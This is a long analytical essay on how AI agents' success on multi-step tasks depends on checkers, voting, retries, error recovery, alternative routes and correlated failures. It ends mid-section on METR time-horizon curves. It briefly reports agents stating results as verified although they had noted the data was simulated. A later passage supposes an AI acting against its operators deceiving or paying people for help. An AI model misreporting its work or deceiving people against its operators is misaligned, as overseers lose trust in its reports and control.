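Here s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − d) is the chance that the checker accepts a given try. With d = 0.9, three tries per step give a 74% chance of completing all ten steps, and further tries can add only about four percentage points. With perfect detection, three tries gave 92%.

If a checker's error rates stay fixed while the worker improves, the checker shifts the success curve without making it steeper in log-odds. At d = 0.9, the ten-step task reaches 10% success when p is 0.28 and 90% when p is 0.90. That rise still spans 3.20 units of log-odds, as it did with no checker, but it comes 2.3 units earlier. If the checker improves along with the worker, as it may when one model does both jobs, the rise gets steeper. For example, if the share of missed errors shrinks by a factor of e for every unit of log-odds the worker gains, the span halves to 1.60 units.

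Rejecting good results does little harm when retries use few resources. If the checker with d = 0.9 also rejects a fifth of the good results, the ten-step ceiling falls from 78% to 74%, and the average number of tries per step rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Rejections do much more harm when there is no second try. Iyengar analyzed a coding agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified, along with another model's estimate of whether each patch was right. With one patch per issue, discarding every patch that scored below 50% lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

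### Why later tries let through more errors

Retrying until an answer passes a test does not always let a weak model match a strong one, though some researchers hoped in 2024 that it could. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They accepted any program that passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked whether it was right with a much larger set of tests. Even with unlimited tries, several weaker models could not reach GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try.

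They also asked how many tries are worthwhile if a wrong program that passes does damage, such as putting a bug into a product. When that damage was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of tries was at most five for all four models in their main comparison, even though the tries themselves carried no penalty. When the damage was large enough, the best number was zero.

The quality of accepted work can fall with more tries even if the agent and checker never change. The agent described earlier succeeds on 95% of tries at easy tasks and 5% at hard ones, with equally many of each. If its checker catches 90% of errors and never rejects good work, 9% of the results accepted on the first try are wrong. That share rises to 49% on the second try and 64% on the third, because nearly all the remaining tasks are hard.

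This also makes the ceiling lower than the agent's average success rate suggests. That average is 50%, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 91%. The actual ceilings are 99% for easy tasks and 34% for hard ones, or 67% overall.

The strength of a checker can also depend on whose work it checks. Iyengar measured the share of wrong HumanEval programs from each of 17 models that passed the original tests. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. In the formula, this reduces what the tests add to the log-odds from about 4.2 to 1.2. Such a checker helps less as the worker improves, so success rises more gradually.

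This result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false acceptances, because the two studies used different measures. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs are accepted, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs are accepted. About 15% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

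For checkers that give a score, the choice of passing mark seems to cause a similar effect. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a stronger and a weaker Llama model under 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). With one fixed passing mark, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar adjusted the mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, this happened under only 9, but software tests can't be adjusted this way.

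### Checkers that share the worker's blind spots

The formula for the ceiling uses the share of the worker's actual errors that the checker catches. Testing the checker on unrelated errors may give a much higher figure, because people and models that are alike tend to overlook the same things.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long had to allow for this. If an operator makes a mistake, how likely is the next person to miss it too? Swain and Guttmann proposed a set of formulas in a 1983 handbook, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine into one. (THERP is the name of Swain and Guttmann's method.) Let m be the checker's chance of missing an error when judging independently. Then

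P(checker misses the error, given that the worker made it) = w + (1 − w)m

where w is the degree of dependence. One way to read this is that the checker repeats the worker's mistake with probability w and otherwise judges independently. The table applies the formula to a worker and a checker who each fail 1 time in 100.

| Dependence | w | Checker misses the worker's error | Both fail | Log-odds added by checking |
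|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 | 2.8 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 | 1.9 |
| High | 1/2 | 51% | 1 in 200 | 0.7 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 | 0 |

When the worker's and checker's failures are highly dependent, improving the checker hardly helps. If its independent miss rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the worker and checker still both fail about 1 time in 200. Reducing the dependence, w, would help far more, for example by choosing a checker that uses different evidence or a different method.

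The values of w are rough guesses. According to Yang and Park, they had no documented technical basis, and engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years, although the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from students operating a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of actions, w ranged from 20% to 100%, but each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so the individual values are unreliable.

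The evidence of shared blind spots is better for AI judges. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges had accepted each wrong answer independently at that rate, about 15% of wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight. In fact, a third were.

Asking more judges therefore didn't help on MATH-500. A majority vote of nine calls accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1% for one randomly chosen judge, but it also accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%. By the checker formula, one call adds 0.61 to the log-odds and the nine-call vote adds 0.58. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers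 to choose from, and by 4.8 points with 64.

A majority vote among judges reinforces whatever most of them already tend to believe about an answer. It filters out errors that judges miss only occasionally, but makes errors that most judges usually miss even more likely to be accepted.

### Voting until one answer leads

Voting can also replace the checker. The worker answers the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose only two answers are possible and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others.

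Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Switching every vote gives a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the switched one. Since the ratio is the same for every such pair, the odds that the right answer wins are also (p/(1 − p))^k, and its chance of winning is

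p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Where a checker with fixed error rates adds to the log-odds of a step, voting multiplies them by k.

| Lead required | Step is right, p = 0.4 | Step is right, p = 0.6 | Step is right, p = 0.8 | Ten steps are right, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single vote) | 40% | 60% | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% | 94% | 55% |
| 3 | 23% | 77% | 98% | 86% |
| 5 | 12% | 88% | 99.9% | 99% |

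Below p = 0.5, the log-odds are negative, so multiplying them makes the result worse. Voting therefore creates a threshold that the product model doesn't have, and it makes the success curve much steeper. With a required lead of three, success on the ten-step task rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.61 to 0.82. That is a width of 1.07 units of log-odds, compared with 3.20 without voting. A higher required lead makes the curve steeper still. For a million-step task with a required lead of 20, success rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.66 to 0.69.

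This gives the missing-skill argument some support. An agent that gets one essential step right 40% of the time has some of the skill, but voting would make it look as if it had none. When its success rate on that step rises above 50%, the whole system can suddenly start working. Retries with a good checker have the opposite effect, making even a weak skill useful.

When more than two answers are possible, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, because the wrong votes may be spread over many answers. It wins as long as no single wrong answer gets more votes. But extra votes don't help on a question where the most common answer is wrong. In data that Iyengar reanalyzed, the model Llama 3 8B got an average competition problem right 27% of the time. With 10,000 answers per problem, at least one was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only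 about 43%.

The derivation also assumes that nothing goes wrong in counting the votes. John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), which asks how to build a dependable machine from parts that fail at random. One of the parts takes three copies of a signal and passes on the majority, but gives the wrong output with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

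ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When η is close to 1/2, each round of voting multiplies its distance from 1/2 by 1.5(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1 only if ε is below 1/6. If ε is higher than that, every round brings the result closer to a coin toss. With a lower ε, voting can keep the error rate below 1/2 indefinitely but can't eliminate errors. The error rate settles at about 15% when ε = 0.1 and just above 1% when ε = 0.01. This limit matters for AI systems when a model combines the answers. If ordinary code counts identical answers, ε is practically zero.

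### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested the voting rule at large scale on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

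Each move was a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. The model received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. It made an error in about 1 in 1,000 steps, and in tests with different numbers of disks, this rate did not rise with the length of the puzzle.

At that error rate, a single run without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes would reduce the expected number of errors to about one and give a 35% chance of a perfect run. With a lead of three, the formula predicts a 99.9% chance. The researchers chose three, and the system completed all the moves without an error.

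The run needed at least three responses per step, or more than three million in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps n, so the total number of calls grows roughly as n ln n. Splitting the task finely was essential for keeping the cost down. If each call had to produce several moves, a response would count as a right vote only if every move were right, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. The researchers estimated that choosing a small model also saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

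The votes were not quite independent. If every step had been equally easy, the first two votes should have both been wrong on no more than one or two steps. These double errors were much more common when the system accepted very long responses and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded responses that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, which they took as signs of faulty reasoning. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

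An obvious objection is that the prompt explained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model only had to apply it to the current position. A short computer program could do the same. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from devising one.

I think the objection limits what we can learn from the experiment about most long tasks, where much of the difficulty is finding the right steps.

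Voting on a plan is also harder than voting on a move, because two good plans rarely match word for word and the most popular plan may be a bad one. A single step that the model usually gets wrong would spoil the run, regardless of the number of votes.

The experiment is still a clear case of composite success rising from practically zero to almost certain without improvement in any subskill. The only changes were in how the work was divided and how the answers were compared.

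### How well agents catch their own errors

Most agents work without a vote on every step, so they depend on noticing mistakes as they go. Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs suggests that the information they need is often available. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

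In 29 runs (31%), an agent, tool or checker flagged that something was wrong. None of the agents' responses fully removed the error, and only four partly removed it, because a new plan typically kept the false belief behind it. Restoring a saved state would often have failed for a similar reason. By the study's estimate, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in something like the plan or the task description, which the agent would have followed again.

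These figures need some caution. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its labels by human annotators. On the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mark 59% of the time, though the two labels don't mean quite the same thing. A reader who knows that a run failed can also spot contrary evidence more easily.

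A sample of only failed runs omits the errors that agents repaired before succeeding. If agents made a serious error in each of 100 runs, then fully repaired it and succeeded in 80, a study of the 20 failures would find no successful repairs.

Wang and colleagues also use a simple model to show why recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent can still fix) or failed for good. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Suppose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. If agents never recover (r = 0), about 11% of runs have not failed for good after 100 steps, including the 5% that are clean. If r = 0.25, about 64% have not failed for good, including the 58% that are clean. The researchers chose these values of q, b and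 r for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability b/(r + b), which is one in six here. Recovery therefore reduces a 3% error rate per step to a failure rate of roughly 0.5%, much as a checker that catches five errors out of six would. This adds about ln 6, or 1.8, to the log-odds of each step, so success comes earlier, but the rise is steeper only if r grows as agents improve.

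How high r can be depends partly on the kind of error the agent has to notice. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. They also cite results for GPT-4 in SWE-agent, an early coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall and 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap probably arises because hard edits are more likely to fail.

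To repair an error properly, an agent also has to find where it began. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on this, using 1,000 agent runs in which people had labeled all 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, agreed with the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. An agent that places the first error too late would return to a point where its work was already wrong.

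The two strongest models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail, one proprietary and one open, both tended to mark incorrect steps as correct. Newer models have since outperformed all 20 models tested, but perfect scores may not be possible because the human annotators initially agreed on only 89% of steps.

A model that finds an error may still fail to fix it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reviews the evidence on models correcting their own reasoning. In a widely cited early study, self-correction without outside information, such as a test result, did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. In a 2025 comparison, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 66% and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model had an accuracy of 94% and corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but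 deeper errors. Similarly, the tasks that remain unsolved after a first round of tries tend to be the hard ones.

A strong model also has more right answers to spoil. If a model with accuracy p corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share g of its right answers, its accuracy improves only if (1 − p)c is greater than pg. With the figures above, GPT-3.5 improves as long as it spoils fewer than 14% of its right answers. The stronger model gains at most one percentage point, and its accuracy falls if it spoils more than 1.1% of its right answers.

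Checking has worked better when an agent can test its work against something outside its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues point to a system that improves database queries by comparing several candidates. Wang and colleagues describe one that updates its record of the task with facts verified in the environment before each planning decision, with reported gains on two agent benchmarks. Judging the intermediate steps can also help. Fan and colleagues had models choose among eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose a right answer 56.6% of the time when it judged only final outcomes and 64.2% when it also judged the steps, while a majority vote reached 49.1%. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 77.4% of the questions, so even the best of these methods missed some right answers that were available.

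## Alternative routes to the same result

More tries and better checks don't help a baker who can't bake at all. But that baker can buy the layers, ice them and drive the cake to the venue, an option the product model leaves out.

### Routes and essential subskills

A route is a set of subskills that is enough to complete the task. For the wedding cake, one route is baking, icing and driving, and another is buying, icing and driving. A subskill is essential if every route needs it, so icing and driving are essential and baking is not.

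Reliability engineers describe machines in the same way. They call a group of parts a path set if the machine works whenever all the parts in the group work, and a cut set if the machine stops whenever all of them fail. A route is a path set, and an essential subskill is a cut set with one member. Baking and buying form a cut set with two members, because losing both stops the baker but losing either one alone doesn't.

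Suppose two routes need ten subskills each and have s of them in common, and every subskill succeeds independently with probability p. Suppose also that the agent can try both routes and recognize a right result. It succeeds if all the shared subskills succeed and so do all the remaining subskills of at least one route:

p^s × [1 − (1 − p^(10 − s))²]

The table gives the results for p = 0.8, and then for the same tasks when the agent lacks one subskill completely.

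| Routes and missing subskill | All subskills at 0.8 | One subskill at zero |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 10.7% | 0% |
| Two separate routes | 20.3% | 10.7% |
| Two routes sharing four subskills, a shared one missing | 18.7% | 0% |
| Two routes sharing four subskills, an unshared one missing | 18.7% | 10.7% |

When every subskill works equally well, sharing four of them lowers success by less than two percentage points. When a subskill is missing, success depends on whether both routes need it. Adding more routes through the same four subskills can't raise success above 0.8^4, or 41%.

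Alternative routes help much more if the agent can switch between them partway. If each of the ten subskills has its own substitute that also works 80% of the time, success is 66%, the same as with two tries at each step. It falls only to 55% when one subskill is missing. The baker can switch, because homemade icing can go on bought layers, but half of an algebraic proof is rarely much use to someone finishing it with geometry.

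The agent also needs time to try more than one route, or a way to pick the right one. If it picks one of two separate routes at random and lacks a subskill that one of them requires, it succeeds only 5% of the time.

The missing-skill argument therefore works only if the missing skill is essential. If the system in that argument, with nine subskills at 0.99 and the tenth at zero, has a workaround for the tenth that succeeds 30% of the time, its success rate is 27% before it learns the missing skill and 91% afterward. That is still a large rise, but nobody who tested the system beforehand would have thought it useless.

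The rules of a test can make a skill essential even when the job doesn't require it. For example, an exam that bans calculators requires mental arithmetic, but an accountant can use a calculator instead.

### Students with more than one strategy

Educational testers have models for tasks with one route and for tasks with several. In the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), each question requires certain skills, and a student either has a skill or lacks it. Students who have every required skill answer correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Everyone else answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

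*Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis* (de la Torre and Douglas, 2008) extends this model by giving each question several lists of required skills, one for each strategy. A student now needs all the skills on at least one list. In the paper's example, 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a student can borrow from the whole number, which gives 3 16/12 − 2 7/12, or turn both numbers into improper fractions, which gives 52/12 − 31/12. Either way the answer is 1 3/4. Both strategies require basic fraction subtraction and simplifying, but borrowing and converting to improper fractions are each needed for only one.

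De la Torre and Douglas compared the models on answers from 2,144 middle-school students to 15 such problems. The single-strategy model was better by 15.42 points on the BIC, which rewards close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A difference that large counts as strong evidence for the single-strategy model. The two models fit the answers about equally well except on the problem 2 − 1/3, where the estimated chance of a lucky guess was 17% in the single-strategy model and 6% in the other. Some students may have solved that problem another way, or the single-strategy list may have included a skill that the problem doesn't need.

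The result doesn't show that students had only one strategy. A second strategy makes a visible difference only for students who have the skills for it but lack the skills for the first, and such students may be rare if those who have one set of skills tend to have the other. The multiple-strategy model also assumed that both strategies are equally prone to error, and the researchers thought this assumption might explain its poorer score.

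In simulations of students who had two strategies, the single-strategy model treated many successes with the second strategy as lucky guesses. Someone testing an AI system could make the same mistake. If the system completes tasks without a subskill the tester thought necessary, its successes may look like luck until someone finds the other route.

The comparison included NIDA, a model that is closer to the product model. It gives each skill one success rate for all questions and multiplies the rates. It did far worse than both DINA models, by about 800 BIC points or more, and its estimates of the share of right answers were off by up to 17 percentage points. The researchers attribute some of this to the fixed rates, which can't allow for a skill being harder to apply in some questions than in others.

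### Several steps or several circuits

A single neural network may also contain more than one route to the same result. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* compares two explanations for why success on some tasks accelerates as language models grow. The several-steps hypothesis is that the model must get a series of reasoning steps right. The multiple-circuits hypothesis is that the model contains several circuits (groups of connections that carry out a computation), any one of which can solve the task.

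The researchers trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. To measure very low success rates, they drew up to 100,000 answers to each question and stopped when one passed. On ordinary tasks such as writing code, the success rate P roughly followed the same kind of scaling law as in Schaeffer and colleagues' example:

P = exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Under this law, a plot of ln(−ln P) against ln N is a straight line with slope −α. If the line bends downward, success is accelerating.

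Both hypotheses start from components that follow this law, but they differ in how the components combine. In the following example, −ln P is 4N^(−0.1) for a component that improves slowly and 40N^(−1) for one that improves fast, where N is model size divided by the smallest model's size.

| Model size | Slow component | Fast component | Both needed (steps) | Better one is enough (circuits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
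| 1 | 1.8% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 67% | 5.4% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% | 13% | 96% |

If the components are steps, the slow one eventually limits the whole task, so the line bends upward. If they are circuits, the fast one takes over between sizes 10 and 100, and the line bends downward. This provably holds for any number of components.

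They then looked at eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Success accelerated on five of them. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded in 100,000 tries, which left too few points to judge. A curve for two circuits fit the accelerating results better than a straight line.

This is weak evidence for multiple circuits. The two-circuit curve has four adjustable constants and the straight line has two, so with at most seven model sizes, the curve's closer fit is unsurprising. Also, the proof rules out the several-steps hypothesis only if each step follows the law, and a task whose steps accelerate can accelerate too.

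Averaging over questions can produce the same bend. Suppose models of every size can answer half of the questions, and success on the other half follows the law exactly. The average is then nearly flat on this plot at first and falls steeply later, even though no question has more than one route. The researchers assumed that the 20 questions in each task were about equally hard.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* became more cautious between versions. A 2023 version covered four of the eight tasks, reported acceleration on all four, and described the work as "refuting prevailing hypotheses". The version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 covers all eight and drops that phrase. Both versions call their test of the circuits hypothesis "superficial", because a good fit doesn't show what happens inside the network.

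No later study seems to have tested the two hypotheses against each other across model sizes. The evidence that circuits compete during training is better. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments in which a network memorized answers and then gradually replaced the memorizing circuit with one that worked on new cases.

The results in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) fit the several-steps hypothesis better. Across 19 models, scores on Korean reasoning problems stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then rose suddenly. Results from the weaker models predicted how well the strongest ones would do at every intermediate step, but not at the last one. Since the last step was a simple division, the researchers suggest that errors from earlier steps had accumulated. The sudden rise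 doesn't contradict the proof about steps, because a product of success rates can look sudden on an ordinary plot and still bend the other way on the ln(−ln P) scale.

### Whether alternatives fail independently

A second route is most valuable if it works when the first one fails. Software engineers have studied this since the late 1970s as N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority output. This was expensive because N versions take about N times as much work as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper.

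Separate teams do not guarantee independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Let θ be the share of all possible versions that would fail on a given input. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ². Over all inputs,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

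Failures are independent overall only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that on 1% of inputs half of all versions fail, and on the rest none do. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen versions would both fail on 1 input in 40,000, but the actual rate is 1 in 400.

Retries are less useful when tasks differ in difficulty, but using a different method can avoid this problem. If methods A and B have failure rates θA and θB that vary by input, the chance that both fail is the product of the average rates plus the covariance of θA and θB. When the methods tend to fail on different inputs, the covariance can be negative, and then they fail together less often than independent methods would.

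The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently is reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. After passing 200 tests, the programs went through a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

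Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its results. More than one student forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the instructions, which an earlier project had tested. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

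Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

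Combining programs still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times, though it would have failed less than once on average if the programs had failed independently. The benefit was also very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest, in which two programs shared a serious fault, averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program.

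When all the programs depend on the same reading of the instructions, understanding the instructions is an essential subskill, even if no one has listed it as one. An agent that misunderstands a task doesn't gain alternative routes by trying three approaches. Different-looking code doesn't guarantee independent failures either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that research on AI-written programs has measured their correctness, diversity and quality, none of which shows whether they fail independently.

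Language models often share errors outside programming too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

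Choosing among models' answers can't help if every answer is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between them predicted only 2.3%. The estimate rests on 17 problems, but such a gap is possible because pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together.

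Even when some model has the right answer, it can be hard to tell which one. For 96.7% of questions in a mixture of easier benchmarks, at least one of 15 models was right, while the best single model was right on 92.3%. Chen tried several routers, programs that choose a model for each question, and none achieved more than about a tenth of the possible gain. One router, GPT-5-mini, received a summary of every model's strengths and chose the same model every time.

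People often recommend combining models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), using pairs drawn from 15 models that judged whether claims were true. Their main method read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

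The formula for two correlated steps shows why the benefit is so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both would accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.36 raises that to 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%. Across pairs of models, the share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so picking accurate models matters more than picking models from different families.

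Correlations of this size reduce the benefit of a second route but don't eliminate it. If failures on the two separate ten-subskill routes in the first table had a correlation of 0.36, the chance of success would be 17% instead of 20%.

### People and tools as substitutes

The most obvious substitute for a skill that an AI system lacks is a person who has it. Suppose again that the system has nine subskills, each with a 99% success rate, and lacks the tenth. A person does the tenth part correctly 95% of the time, and each handoff, to the person and back, succeeds 98% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 83% of the time. If the AI later gains the tenth skill, also with a 99% success rate, the task's success rate rises only to 90%.

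The change in speed can be far larger. If the AI does its nine parts in an hour and the person replies a day later, the task takes 25 hours with the person and little more than an hour without. If people must still do a tenth of the original work, the whole can be at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. This limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, no longer applies when AI can do the last tenth as well.

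People also limit how much work AI can do. A thousand copies of a system that each need ten minutes of help per hour would keep about 167 people busy around the clock. The last skill can therefore cause a sudden change in speed, price and quantity even if it barely changes the chance of completing a single task. This may matter more for a claim about sudden economic effects than a change in the success rate. It should be easier to predict, though, because people would already be using the system and would know which part of the work they still had to do.

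In some situations people can't or won't supply what an AI system lacks. A robot that starts to fall can't wait for advice. In research, the missing part may be an idea that nobody has had. People may refuse to help with a crime, and an AI system acting against its operators' wishes can't openly ask them for help. A system may therefore need a skill for some harmful tasks that it doesn't need for ordinary work, unless it can deceive someone or pay them to help. But if a person wants to use AI for harm and can supply the missing skill, a test of the AI alone will underestimate what the two can do together.

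A language model that is bad at multiplying long numbers can write a short program to do it. This replaces multiplication with three subskills: noticing that it needs the program, writing it correctly and using the output. If each independently works 95% of the time, the tool route succeeds about 86% of the time. That is much better than direct multiplication for a model that multiplies correctly 5% of the time, but worse for one that does so 99% of the time.

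An agent has to recognize that it needs help before it will turn to a person or a tool. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents rarely acted on evidence that something was wrong. If the system with nine good subskills asks for help in only half of the cases where it should, its success rate falls from 83% to 42%, however skilled the person is.

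## What agents' success curves reveal about task structure

If an agent can repair its mistakes or find a way around them, its success rate should fall less on longer tasks than the product model predicts. METR has the most detailed data on how success falls as tasks get longer. Several researchers have tried to infer from the shape of the decline whether agents recover from errors, but they have reached opposite conclusions from much the same data.

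### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with 50% probability. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent on every task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate S at human time t:

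S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the task's length halves the odds. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

METR counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks, so it would treat a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

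### A constant hazard

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by doing one day's work twice. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This is the product model in continuous time. Divide a task of t minutes into steps of length d, each with a failure probability of λd. The chance that every step succeeds is (1 − λd)^(t/d), which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter. The hazard λ is the same in every minute of human work, and the result doesn't depend on how finely one divides the task. Like a radioactive isotope, the agent has a half-life h, which is also its 50% horizon:

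S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting S to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon that is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. By eye, the exponential curve fit METR's results about as well as the log-logistic curve did, and it has one adjustable parameter instead of two.

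The 50% and 80% horizons had also doubled at nearly the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. We would expect this if progress reduces the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task, whatever the shape of the success curve.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The evidence about recovery is weaker than it looks, because in Wang and colleagues' recovery model, an agent that repairs five out of six errors also fails at a nearly constant, though lower, rate after the first few steps. Such recovery lengthens the agent's half-life but barely changes the shape of its success curve.

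### A hazard that seems to fall

Nine months later, Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data that January. A Weibull curve has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

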